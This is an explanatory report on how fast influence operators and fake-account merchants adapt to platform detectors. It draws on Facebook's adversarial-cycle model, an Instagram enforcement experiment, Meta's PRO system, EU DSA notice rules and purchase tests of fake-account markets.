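# How quickly adversaries adapt to deployed detectors of coordinated inauthentic behavior

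## What platforms detect, and what counts as adaptation

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) means accounts working together while deceiving others about who runs them. Facebook, now owned by Meta, introduced the term in 2018. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran networks of fake accounts, had used social media to reach Americans, and the platforms had no clear rules against it. Accounts engaged in CIB usually serve an influence operation, an organized effort to sway public debate that hides who is behind it. Platforms search for these operations and carry out takedowns, each of which removes a set of accounts, pages or domains attributed to one operation. The operators then open new accounts, change how the accounts behave, or go elsewhere.

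How fast adversaries adapt determines how long a detector stays useful. A detector here is any deployed means of finding fake or coordinated accounts, whether a rule, a trained classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort accounts or posts), a network analysis or a team of investigators. "Speed of adaptation" can refer to several different quantities, and published figures often mix them.

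### A definition built on behavior

Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to the public in a short video that distinguished it from "fake news". Gleicher (2019) explained the reasoning in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. Most of what manipulation campaigns share isn't provably false, he wrote, and would be acceptable political speech if real people posted it. Facebook therefore acts on the deception, not the message. Toning down the content does little to protect an operator, who has to change the behavior that gives the accounts away.

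Meta's current policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines CIB as a particularly sophisticated kind of inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so counts of networks under the old and new definitions cover slightly different things. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) compared Facebook's category with Twitter's "information operations" and Google's "coordinated influence operation campaigns" and found that the three overlap but are not identical.

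Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) traces the operations the company has disrupted since its public reporting began to 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). Some operators are state bodies or close to them. ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019, ran invented local media brands aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election. Other operators are firms for hire. One network run from Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, promoted separate causes in Togo, France and Australia, probably for separate clients. States also hire firms. The Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, is one of the main actors behind Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation that Meta tracks.

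Sellers of fake engagement, who deal in likes, followers and ready-made accounts, are a borderline case of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Gleicher's 2019 policy classed spam and fake engagement as "inauthentic behavior", with penalties ranging from a warning to removal, and reserved CIB for operations centered on fake accounts. In practice the two overlap. A network from France and Spain in Meta's 2026 report used some profiles that apparently came from account farms, businesses that produce accounts in bulk. Culliford's *US a top target for foreign, domestic influence operations* reports a view from Facebook that much of the activity, by volume, comes from people seeking money, including marketing firms. The distinction matters for how fast operators adapt, because a seller whose income depends on working accounts has a different reason to hurry than a government ministry with an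 annual budget.

### How a platform finds a network

A platform's first chance to catch an operation comes when the operation gets online, before it can deceive anyone. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides an operation into ten possible steps. The first is acquiring assets, which means getting an internet address, probably an email address or phone number for verification, and then the accounts. A platform can check these at sign-up. In the paper's hypothetical example, investigators notice that an operation registers its accounts through one obscure email provider and gives them computer-generated faces. A rule that looks for both traits might stop the next batch of accounts before they post anything.

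Accounts that get through then face automated checks on their activity. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that ran about 25 billion checks a day, covering every read and write action on the site. When a user's action had to wait for the result, the system kept the wait under 50 milliseconds. Its classifiers used features, which are measurable properties of an action or account, such as the reputation of an internet address or the number of times users had posted a link in the past hour. Analysts then wrote policies based on the classifiers' scores. One published policy moves a message to the spam folder if it contains a link, the score for a fake sender exceeds 0.41 and the score for a bad link exceeds 0.74. Besides deletion, the slides for *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011) list other possible responses, including picture puzzles meant to stop automated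 programs, verification by text message, password resets and blocks.

A carefully run fake account may pass all of these checks, since nothing it does looks odd on its own. Network analysis instead examines what accounts have in common. In July 2018, for example, Facebook found that a known Internet Research Agency account had been an administrator of a Page belonging to a newly discovered group.

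Human investigators continue where automated systems find no more links between accounts, and they often start from a tip. Facebook (2018) reported that the security company FireEye alerted it to a network of Pages and accounts from Iran, and that its own staff then found more. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) credits one discovery to information from Google's threat analysts and another, in Romania, to Meta's own inquiry. Governments also supply leads. Taiwanese officials flagged accounts that Meta then took down, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*.

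Investigators do not always act as soon as they can. Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, explained in one of the 2018 posts that his team would wait while it was still learning about a campaign, since early action might tip off the operators. It would act once further analysis turned up little. If an election was approaching, Facebook might act sooner to limit harm, or wait so that the operators had no time to regroup before the vote. The aim is to remove the whole network at once, which Meta says makes it harder for the operators to come back.

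### The adversarial cycle

The best-known model of what happens next comes from the Immune System paper, which contrasts this task with most machine learning. People who use a search engine want it to learn what good results look like, whereas attackers create the patterns a detector looks for and do not want it to learn them. The result is a repeating sequence of four phases, which the paper calls the adversarial cycle.

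1. **Attack.** The operation runs and the defender has not noticed it. Only the attacker's resources and the site's general rate limits hold it back.
2. **Detect.** The defender has noticed and is preparing a response, for instance by training a model or extending a list of bad links. The attack still works.
3. **Defense.** The response is in place and the attack no longer works, but the attacker has yet to find this out.
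4. **Mutate.** The attacker has found out and is changing the method to get around the response. When the new method works, the next Attack phase begins.

The attacker controls the first two phases and the defender the last two. Each phase belongs to the side whose method is working at the time, so the attacker controls the Detect phase, and the defender controls the phase in which the attacker is developing something new. Each side tries to lengthen its own phases and shorten the other's, and the defender wins when the attack is no longer worthwhile for the attacker.

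The paper illustrates the first two phases with a phishing attack, an attempt to steal passwords through fake login pages. At hour 0, a small set of accounts began sending messages with a link. Some recipients entered their passwords, and the attackers used those recipients' accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours, the volume was growing exponentially. The system detected the attack in hour 8. It responded immediately and kept improving its response, returning stolen accounts to their owners, and the number of messages fell as the attackers ran out of accounts.

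Those eight hours are a detection lag, the time an operation runs before the defender finds it. They don't measure how soon the same attackers found a way around the response. The paper's only material on that is a remark that the Defense and Mutate phases may in some cases be short, and an older, undated example. In that example, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, and Facebook filtered on the text. The phishers then disguised the text and varied their channels. Facebook turned to users' spam reports and the messages' IP addresses, which forced the attackers to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers.

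This is why the engineers chose features by how hard they are for the attacker to change. New wording takes almost no effort, while new internet addresses are harder to get, so a detector built on addresses should last longer even if a text filter scores better at launch. The other way to lengthen the defender's phases is to hide the response. For example, Facebook could let a suspected phisher keep seeing his own messages while hiding them from everyone else. An experiment on Instagram later tested how much it matters what attackers can see of enforcement.

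Stein and colleagues also argued that response speed can matter more than classifier accuracy. In their example, a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000. If the rate applies to the users affected, the first classifier makes 20 mistakes and the second makes 1,000. They added that engineers who keep refining one model neglect other attacks, and that the attack changes while they work, so their training examples become outdated.

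This argument fits phishing better than it fits influence operations. Phishers use stolen accounts to steal more every hour, whereas a network of fake commentators may spend months gathering followers, so a day's delay does much less harm. A false positive can also do more harm, because the account wrongly removed may belong to someone with a sincere political opinion. In the 2011 paper's terms, Greene's practice of waiting deliberately extends the attacker's phases in exchange for a more complete removal. Acting quickly is better when damage compounds and the defender can respond piece by piece, but waiting is better when a partial response would mainly show the operator what to fix.

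### Four ways to measure adaptation

The cycle describes a change of method, but an operator who loses accounts can buy more of the same kind without changing method. Separate measures are therefore needed for what happens after enforcement.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement time | A removal | The operator has working accounts or domains again, with or without any change of method |
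| Evasion time | A detector's deployment | The operator's changed behavior gets past that detector |
| Tactic-shift time | A stated event, such as a takedown | The operator changes its general method: its platform, format or type of persona |

A persona is an invented identity, with a name, history and style, that an operator posts under. Evasion time is the combined length of the cycle's Defense and Mutate phases. Replacement time doesn't correspond to any fixed part of the cycle. An operator with spare accounts can replace lost ones within minutes and still remain in the Mutate phase if the same detector catches the new accounts as fast as he adds them.

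The fourth measure, detector decay, describes the detector rather than the operator. It is the accuracy a fixed detector loses as the accounts it faces differ more from those it was built on. A researcher measures it by running an unchanged classifier on successively newer accounts and recording the drop in its score. Evasion is one of several causes. Stein and colleagues noted that a change in Facebook's own interface could break a model by changing what a feature meant. A classifier can therefore decay when no operator has changed tactics, and it can keep its average accuracy while one determined operator evades it.

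Even a single measure can give several figures for the same event, depending on which date is used. Suppose a platform removes a network on 1 January, the operator creates successor accounts on 10 January, and the platform finds them on 1 March. The replacement time is 9 days if measured to the accounts' creation and 59 days if measured to their discovery, because the second figure includes the platform's detection lag of 50 days. If the platform had found the same accounts on 1 February, the second figure would have been 31 days, and the operator would have looked almost twice as fast without having done anything differently. If the platform published its report on 1 June, a reader who had only that report and took its date as the date of return would get 151 days.

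Creation dates can also mislead, because operators can use accounts created well in advance. Meta's 2026 report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be used once they had aged. They turned up in a fraud investigation, but an influence operator can use the same kind of account. If the successors in the example had existed since 1 December, the replacement time by creation date would be minus 31 days. The date an account first takes part in the operation is a better marker, though outsiders can rarely establish it once the platform has removed the posts.

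Tactic shifts are harder to date because someone has to decide how large a change counts. Doppelganger's activity on Meta's platforms stopped suddenly in late January 2026 and resumed in March with the same methods but a new target country, Hungary. The gap is not a replacement time, because Meta does not tie the pause to any particular removal. *Old Meets New in Online Influence* (Goldstein, 2024) quotes Meta's observation that many of the shifts it sees on its own services do not appear elsewhere on the internet, where the operators keep to older tactics. A tactic-shift time from one platform may therefore describe a small part of an operation that otherwise continues unchanged.

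### What takedown reports leave out

Most of the dates that outsiders have come from the platforms' takedown reports, which contain only the operations that somebody caught. Meta concludes in its 2026 report that behavioral detection still works against operations that use AI, and cites as evidence that it found the networks in the report through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis. The conclusion may be correct, but this evidence could hardly have contradicted it, because a network that had hidden those signals successfully would not have been in the report. Meta also cautions on its policy page that the reports do not cover all enforcement, so the published cases are only a selection of the operations it catches.

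François and douek attribute part of the selection to how the reports came about. Disclosure began in 2017 under pressure from Congress and the press, and companies learned from one another's announcements. Twitter, for example, found 22 accounts on its own platform by following up on roughly 450 that Facebook had shared. Discovery dates therefore cluster when attention is high and when a partner passes on a lead, regardless of what the operators are doing. They also argue that the categories' vague boundaries give platforms perverse incentives in what they look for and announce, and distort the public's idea of influence operations.

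Platforms publish their findings after a delay that varies. The Doppelganger pause of January to March 2026 became public in August, on the 27th according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). Meta's report is labeled "H2 2026" but covers actions taken mainly in the first half of that year. The publishing schedule has also changed. Meta's list of its threat reports shows one for each quarter up to May 2025, then nothing until a double issue in December, and half-yearly reports from March 2026. If returns are measured by report date, operators will seem to have slowed down in 2025, but the change was in Meta's publishing schedule.

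Silence after a takedown is hard to interpret. The operator may have given up, may be preparing to return, or may have already returned without being noticed. Statisticians have methods for handling events that have not happened by the end of a study, such as deaths among patients who are still alive, but these methods assume that researchers would have seen the event if it had occurred. Researchers may miss an operator's return, and the returns they miss are likely to include the most skillful ones. Average return times from takedown reports can therefore make adaptation look slower than it is, because they miss operators who returned quickly and unseen, or faster than it is, because they omit operators who quit for good.

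Attribution, the judgment of who is behind a network, adds further doubt, because a return time exists only if the old and new networks have the same operator. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, described this problem when the company removed 32 Pages and accounts in July 2018. The network had shared an administrator with the Internet Research Agency (IRA) and used some similar methods. But real political groups had also dealt with the agency's accounts, and its methods were by then public, so others could copy them. The group "might be the IRA with improved capabilities, or it could be a separate group", he wrote. The case gives a measurable adaptation time only if the first explanation is right, since a separate group would be a newcomer. Attribution also gets harder as operators improve, because the more thoroughly an operator changes, the weaker the evidence linking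 the new network to the old one.

### Description and cause

Enforcement made an operator change only if the operator would otherwise have changed later or not at all. Controlled experiments can test this. In Facebook's Immune System, a policy could divide the affected users into a regular group, which received the response, and a smaller holdout group, which did not. If users are assigned at random, a later difference between the groups is the effect of the response. Facebook used holdouts to evaluate its classifiers, for example by checking whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. The same design can measure adaptation, but an operator with accounts in both groups can compare them and may learn faster than under uniform enforcement.

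Only a platform can run such a test on its live defenses. Goldstein points out that independent researchers seldom know how a company found a network or what its filters flag, and that platforms often ban the dummy accounts outsiders might use to find out. Outsiders can instead test a classifier on accounts from different years, which measures the loss of accuracy well but doesn't establish its cause.

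Case reports describe the order of events. Meta's 2026 report also claims that operators have to keep changing their methods because platforms keep acting against them, and that their campaigns get worse as a result. This may well be true, but the report has no comparison group of operations left alone, and other explanations fit the same events. For example, Doppelganger returned in March 2026 to target Hungary shortly before the country voted. A client's wishes would explain that target and timing with or without pressure from Meta.

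A single well-dated case can establish that an operator is able to recover within a given time. If an operator has working domains again four days after losing the old ones, then four days can be enough, regardless of the average or what prompted the effort.

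## How the attacker's view of enforcement sets the speed of evasion

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes a controlled test that researchers from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego ran on Instagram's live defenses in 2017. The researchers responded to the same kind of abuse in two ways and observed how the operators reacted to each. They either blocked an action immediately or let it succeed and undid it a day later.

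### The services

The operators were account automation services, which sold fake engagement. Customers gave a service their Instagram passwords, and its software followed accounts and liked posts in their names. Boostgram, Instalex and Instazood aimed these actions at strangers, some of whom would follow back. Hublaagram and Followersgratis had their customers' accounts follow and like one another. The customers were real people who also used their accounts normally, so Instagram did not want to ban the accounts outright.

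These businesses had a good deal to lose. DeKoven and colleagues estimated their combined income at more than $1 million a month. Over 90 days in late 2017, Hublaagram had about a million active customers and Boostgram about 12,000. Instalex and Instazood had about 122,000 together, counted as one because they were franchises of the same company and the researchers could not separate their traffic.

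To find the services' traffic, the researchers registered more than 150 honeypot (bait) accounts, recorded the technical traces each service left on them, and searched for the same traces across Instagram. They dropped Followersgratis at this stage because Instagram's existing defenses already constrained it. They expected the services to evade whatever triggered a response, so they used a separate signal for the penalties. A service that learned to avoid the penalty would still show up in the measurements.

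### The design

The separate signal was an activity threshold. Each service sent its traffic through a few autonomous systems, which are large blocks of internet addresses under one operator, such as a hosting company. Where legitimate users shared an autonomous system with a service, the researchers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of daily likes or follows among accounts that used no service, so at most about 1% of those accounts would exceed it. Where all the traffic came from the services, they set it at the 25th percentile of the services' own activity. They fixed the thresholds at the start of each experiment so that no service could shift them by changing its volume.

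Instagram responded only to actions above the threshold. Blocking made the action fail immediately, while delayed removal let a follow go through as usual and deleted it one day later. Instagram could not apply the delay to likes, so the two responses can be compared only on follows.

The researchers divided Instagram accounts into ten bins of equal size. They applied blocking to one bin, delayed removal to another, and neither to a control bin. This first phase ran for six weeks and affected at most 20% of each service's customers. In a second phase, they applied delayed removal to 90% of accounts for one week and blocking to those same accounts the next, again leaving the control bin alone.

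### How the services reacted

All the services responded immediately when their follows were blocked. They cut the number of follows per account to just below the threshold, then occasionally tested whether more would get through. The services behaved so similarly that DeKoven and colleagues concluded the responses were automated, and they found a publicly available program for one of the services that included code for detecting blocks.

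Only Hublaagram, which earned most of its money from likes, reacted when likes were blocked, and it took about three weeks to do so. The researchers suspect that Hublaagram first had to write code to recognize a blocked like. If so, most of that time went into programming, and the same operator could take anywhere from less than a day to most of a month to adapt to a block, depending on what its software already did.

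None of the services reacted to delayed removal in six weeks. Because a service might easily overlook a loss that affected one customer in ten, the researchers ran a second phase, in which delayed removal covered 90% of accounts for a week. Boostgram, their representative example, did not change its behavior that week. When blocking replaced delayed removal, Boostgram cut its follows back to the threshold.

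Instagram then kept blocking likes and delaying the removal of follows for some months. All the services eventually moved their likes to other autonomous systems, where the block did not affect them. One did so through a large network of proxies (intermediaries that hide where traffic comes from). Hublaagram still could not deliver reliably, and after a few months it listed everything it sold as "out of stock" and stopped taking payments. Instalex and Instazood, which must have moved their follows elsewhere at some point, brought them back to the original autonomous system, where Instagram was still removing follows after a delay.

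These times cover two different kinds of evasion. A service can avoid detection by dropping below the threshold, but Instagram still achieves its aim of removing the excess follows. This took services less than a day for follows and about three weeks for likes. Services can also evade the detector at full volume by moving to another network, which DeKoven and colleagues date only to the "additional months" of the follow-up. For delayed removal, we have only a lower bound, since there was no evasion within six weeks or in the week of wide coverage.

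### Why a block informs the operator

When a platform blocks a request, the program that sent it detects the failure immediately and can match it to a particular action, account and daily total. A service with thousands of customers records thousands of these failures a day. DeKoven and colleagues call the block an oracle, because it reveals what Instagram can detect. If the failures stop after the service lowers its volume, it knows roughly where the threshold is.

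With delayed removal, every request succeeds, and the only sign of trouble is that some follows are missing a day later. Follows also disappear for other reasons. Several of the services offered to unfollow accounts automatically after a while, and such unfollows made up 25% of the actions by Instalex and Instazood and 17% of those by Boostgram. An operator would have to notice the unexplained losses among these and then work out which feature of the traffic had caused them. DeKoven and colleagues call the time this takes "debug time", and it lengthens the Defense phase of the adversarial cycle.

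Operators also learn about enforcement from their customers. The researchers monitored what customers told the services and found that some interventions drew very vocal complaints. Even an operator with no code to detect blocks would hear from people who had paid for likes and not received them. Delayed removal provokes fewer complaints, which gives the operator less reason to investigate.

### Less visible, or less harmful?

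The services may also have ignored delayed removal because it hurt their business less than blocking did. Boostgram, Instalex and Instazood sold return follows. Instagram notifies people as soon as someone follows them, and between 10% and 16% of the strangers followed the honeypots back. As DeKoven and colleagues describe it, delayed removal deletes only the follows that customers' accounts sent out, though they write that it cleans up the follows as if they had never happened. If a customer's account sent out 1,000 follows and Instagram deleted them the next day, the customer could keep 100 to 160 new followers, whereas a block would have prevented the customer from gaining them.

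Hublaagram gives a cleaner comparison because its follows went from one customer to another, so removing a follow took away nearly everything that blocking it would have. Hublaagram reacted to blocked follows and ignored removed ones, which suggests that the visibility of the enforcement was the cause. However, Hublaagram's paid plans were for likes, so few paying customers had reason to complain about vanished follows. Visibility probably explains much of the difference, but the experiment can't show how much.

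The return follows also show how a delay can hurt the defender. Delayed removal suits abuse whose harm builds up over time. Deleting an artificial follow after a day restores a count that matters mainly over months, but deleting a false report about a polling station after a day may accomplish very little, because people have already read it and passed it on.

The experiment covered a very large number of accounts but only a handful of businesses, all observed around 2017. Such operators may adapt unusually quickly. Meta (2026) still counts financially motivated actors "among the most adaptable adversaries" it faces. A government contractor that runs 40 personas by hand may have no software that registers a block and no customers to complain, but its staff can check from outside whether the personas' posts appear. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on an influence operation, so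 the net effect of these differences on the speed of adaptation is unknown.

### Changing the response instead of hiding it

In the following years, Instagram used open countermeasures as well as concealed ones. In November 2018, it began messaging people who had shared their login details with such services and telling them to change their passwords, Fortune (2018) reported. The services could not get around this by rerouting traffic, because a new password locks them out of the account.

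Meta later automated the choice of response. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, describe a system (PRO) for accounts that software appears to be using for scraping, the bulk copying of other users' data. Meta's classifiers first flag an account. PRO then predicts, for each available response, how much scraping the account will do afterwards, how many days its owner will remain active, and how likely the owner is to file a bug report. It computes a weighted sum,

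score = w₁ × scraping + w₂ × lost active days + w₃ × bug reports,

and picks the response with the lowest score. The weights express how much scraping Meta will tolerate to spare legitimate users, and a controller adjusts them to keep the costs to users within a budget. PRO draws each prediction at random from a range of plausible values, so it sometimes tries a response whose effect it is unsure of. It also retrains every day, with more weight on recent data. If scrapers learn to get around one response, the predictions for that response worsen and PRO uses it less.

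In 2023 experiments, Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned flagged accounts to PRO or to the existing hand-written rules. Over two weeks, PRO reduced the weighted volume of scraping on Instagram by 59%, from about 16,700 requests per account to 6,830. On Facebook, it reduced scraping by 4.5%. They attribute the gap mostly to the rules PRO replaced, because Instagram's simply disabled any account above a certain score, while Facebook's were more refined.

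One of their case studies comes close to showing when scrapers evaded a measure. Meta added a warning notice on Instagram that stopped a suspected account's requests until someone acknowledged it. Between 24 March and 6 April 2023, adding the warning cut scraping by 15%, and PRO chose it 13% of the time. Meta then enlarged the test, and between 25 April and 8 May PRO chose the warning only 4% of the time. Analysts found that some scrapers resumed almost immediately after receiving it. If the warning went live around the start of the first period, some operators needed at most about six weeks to get past it. The paper does not establish how many did. The fall from 13% to 4% reflects a drop in PRO's estimate of how well the warning worked, and the enlarged test may have brought in different kinds of accounts.

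Total scraping nevertheless fell by 24% between 6 April and 8 May, according to Wilson and colleagues, though this before-and-after comparison had no control group. In another case, a bug trapped legitimate users in an identity check, and PRO stopped using the check within two days without any engineer stepping in. A defender who can switch that fast has less need to keep each response secret. Nearly all of PRO's responses were visible, since they logged people out, sent them a code or showed them a puzzle. Wilson and colleagues did not test hidden responses against visible ones, so their results don't show which last longer.

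### Secrecy and the wrongly penalized user

A hidden penalty also affects legitimate users, who are no better able to notice it than the operators are. DeKoven and colleagues report only a handful of complaints from legitimate users, whose cases they corrected by hand. But someone who doesn't know that Instagram deleted a follow won't complain about it, so complaints undercount mistakes most when the response is well hidden. The classifiers behind the PRO experiments were right more than 90% of the time, but even at that rate, up to about 55,000 of the 546,000 accounts in PRO's Instagram group could have been legitimate.

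European law now limits this kind of secrecy. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text issued by the Council of the European Union, requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account for illegality or a breach of their terms. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, and it applies at the latest from the date of the restriction. The statement must set out the facts the platform relied on, say whether it used automated means, and explain how to contest the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, starting on the day the platform informs them, so the period has no start date for a user the platform never informs.

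The DSA makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and its preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as ways of spreading it. Services like Hublaagram may well fall under the exception. A covert political campaign is less likely to, because its messages usually aren't commercial. On a plain reading, a platform that quietly demotes a suspected network of fake commentators owes an explanation to each account for which it has contact details.

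*The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes what was, as far as Leerssen knew, the first court ruling on the point. It involved a genuine user, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic who had posted about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child abuse material. An automated system on X, formerly Twitter, flagged the post and made his account hard to find. He learned of this from other users on 13 October 2023, but X's lawyers did not tell him which post was responsible until 12 January 2024. X argued that explaining its decision to every such user would be disproportionate. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had breached Article 17 and said that a large platform could not use the number of messages it carries as an excuse.

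Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objected that a duty to give users reasons for moderation forces sites to explain themselves to trolls and appears to outlaw hidden action against malicious users. Leerssen agrees that notices could in theory help spammers get around moderation, and that Article 17 has no general exception for such cases. He considers the risk remote because platforms so often fail to give reasons at all. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organization, made a similar charge in a complaint against Facebook, arguing that people who don't know why they lost an account can hardly contest the decision. Leerssen's view is persuasive about present practice but less reassuring about full compliance, since a prompt notice to every account in a network would give its operator much the same information as a block.

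A platform can, however, delay a penalty without concealing it. Article 17 sets when the platform must explain a restriction, but not how soon after an offense it must impose one. Instagram could wait a day, then remove the follows and notify the account holder. The operator would still learn that the account had been detected, but later, and without being able to tie the penalty to one action. DeKoven and colleagues did not test delayed removal with a notice, so we don't know how much of the advantage would remain.

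A later ruling in Mekić's dispute with X made a similar distinction. On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give him extensive access to his personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the judges read X's internal moderation notes unredacted and rejected most of its claims to secrecy, because X had pointed only to a general risk that people would circumvent its systems. They let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, but not the dates, because they accepted that bot operators could exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond.

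## How fast removed accounts are replaced: the market in fake accounts

Operators who can't tell what exposed their accounts can still buy new ones from merchants who sell fake accounts in bulk. For operators who rely on these merchants, replacement time depends largely on how quickly the merchants can restock after a removal. Researchers have measured this by buying accounts from them.

### How merchants make accounts

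Bulk registration starts with software that fills in a platform's sign-up form thousands of times. Platforms try to block it with measures such as CAPTCHAs (picture puzzles), codes sent by email or to a phone, and limits on how many accounts can come from one internet address. Account merchants get past these measures by buying or renting puzzle solutions, email accounts, phone numbers and internet addresses from other businesses. They sell the finished accounts to spammers, resellers and other buyers.

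Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, studied 27 merchants of fake Twitter accounts with Twitter's cooperation. From June 2012 to April 2013 they placed orders about every two weeks, typically for 1,000 accounts, and bought 121,027 in total. The merchants had confirmed an email address for 77% of these and solved a CAPTCHA for 35%. Of the sign-up attempts that met a CAPTCHA, 92% failed, but the merchants' software could keep trying. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without.

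Phone verification raised prices much more. Twitter did not require it at the time, but many of the merchants also sold Facebook accounts. They asked 10 cents for a Facebook account without a verified phone number and between 45 cents and $1.50 for an account with one.

Supply was normally plentiful. The median price of a Twitter account was four cents. Merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days, and some gave customers 48 hours to request replacements for accounts that did not work. A buyer could usually replace 1,000 lost accounts within a day for about $40.

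### Twitter's mass suspension

Thomas and colleagues then helped Twitter remove the merchants' accounts all at once. They had trained a classifier on the accounts they bought, using patterns in how the merchants' software registered accounts. For example, some programs reused part of a user's first name in the screen name, and one seller's program completed the sign-up form within a second. Twitter ran the classifier over every account registered since March 2012 and suspended several million. The researchers estimate that these were 95% of the accounts the 27 merchants had registered, including those already sold.

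Immediately afterwards, the researchers placed 16 orders with the ten merchants they believed held the largest stocks. They received 14,067 accounts, but Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. One merchant said that all his stock and every other seller's was gone, and added, "Don't know what twitter has done". Like the automation services in the Instagram experiment, the merchants saw at once that the platform had caught them. But a single sweep didn't give them a series of successes and failures that they could use to work out how.

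Two weeks after the suspension, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts. This time Twitter had suspended 54%.

These two figures give a rough speed of recovery. Suppose the blocked share *b* fell exponentially, so that after *t* days

b(t) = 0.90 × e^(−kt).

Setting b(14) = 0.54 gives k = ln(0.90 / 0.54) / 14, or about 0.0365 per day. The blocked share would then halve about every 19 days (ln 2 / k).

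However, two points can't show that the decline was exponential, because many other curves pass through them. A linear decline would bring the blocked share to zero on day 35, when an exponential one would still leave it at 25%. The merchants may also have kept selling blocked accounts for ten days and then switched to fresh ones all at once. The samples may differ too, since Thomas and colleagues don't say whether the second purchase was split among the same merchants in the same proportions. The figures are also less precise than the large number of accounts suggests, because accounts in one order tend to come from the same batch, and a single merchant with fresh stock could shift the total considerably.

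On the day of the suspension, about nine in ten of the purchased accounts did not work, but about 1,400 did. An operator could therefore have replaced lost accounts immediately by ordering ten times as many as he needed. At the median price, that would have raised the cost of a working account from 4 cents to 40 cents. Two weeks later, the cost would have been about 9 cents. List prices did not rise appreciably, so they did not reflect the higher cost of a working account.

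The recovery shows how fast merchants could produce new accounts more than how fast they could evade detection. Twitter had applied the classifier to past registrations but had not yet built it into the sign-up process. A merchant could therefore keep using software that left the patterns the classifier detected, and the new accounts might survive until someone ran the classifier again. If Twitter had checked each new registration for those patterns, merchants would have had to change their software before they could restock, and nobody measured how long that would have taken.

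The purchases do show how often the software changed before this classifier was in use. Thomas and colleagues trained the classifier separately for several merchants, using accounts bought up to a given date, and tested it on all the accounts they bought from that merchant, before or after that date. One merchant's patterns barely changed, so a classifier trained on two purchases could recognize the rest. Other merchants' patterns stayed stable for long periods, then shifted for several merchants at once, around October 2012 and again around January 2013. The researchers suspect that these merchants used the same software and received the same update, or that some resold accounts from a common source.

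Those shifts came before the mass suspension, so they can't have been a response to it. A classifier built on such patterns could work well for months and then start missing accounts from several merchants in the same week. An average monthly loss of accuracy would hide how sudden that drop was.

### Purchase tests from 2019 to 2025

The Twitter study covers one platform and one large removal. Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organization in Riga, has repeatedly run a different kind of purchase test, in which its researchers buy fake engagement for their own posts and watch how the platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025.

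For that round they opened 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten providers and identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered them. Four weeks after the purchase they counted how much of the engagement remained, and after five weeks they checked which of the accounts still existed.

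On average, the platforms had removed about 20% of the accounts after five weeks in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. The average rose to 50.4% in 2025, but that is a simple mean of seven results ranging from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

The researchers added Bluesky in 2025, but this did not cause the jump. Without Bluesky the mean would be 49.7%, and without VKontakte as well it would be 40.4%, still about three times the 2024 average. The researchers also enlarged the pool of providers, which may matter more because the new ones may have used accounts that were easier to catch.

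If an operator loses half its accounts in five weeks, the damage depends on what new ones cost. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also collected average account prices from three markets. The last column below combines their two sets of figures to estimate the cost of replacing the losses from a stock of 1,000 accounts.

| Platform | Removed after five weeks | Price of one account (euro cents) | Cost of replacing the losses |
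|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 71.5 | €686 |
| X | 82% | 1.3 | €11 |
| YouTube | 55% | 6.7 | €37 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 11.6 | €64 |
| Facebook | 39% | 8.6 | €34 |
| Instagram | 22% | 0.8 | €2 |
| TikTok | 4% | 7.2 | €3 |

X removed more of the accounts than any other platform except VKontakte, yet an operator could replace the accounts lost on X in five weeks for about €11. An X account in 2025 cost well under half of what Thomas and colleagues had paid for a Twitter account twelve years earlier. VKontakte was the only platform where replacement would have cost a noticeable sum, because accounts there were both expensive and frequently removed.

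These prices are for ordinary accounts; more elaborate ones cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts whose stock includes accounts with 1,000 followers and accounts that have passed an identity check. The wholesaler advertises 24-hour automatic delivery at about $3.20 an account. Replacing 1,000 accounts would cost about $3,200, which is little for a government but may be too much for a seller of cheap likes.

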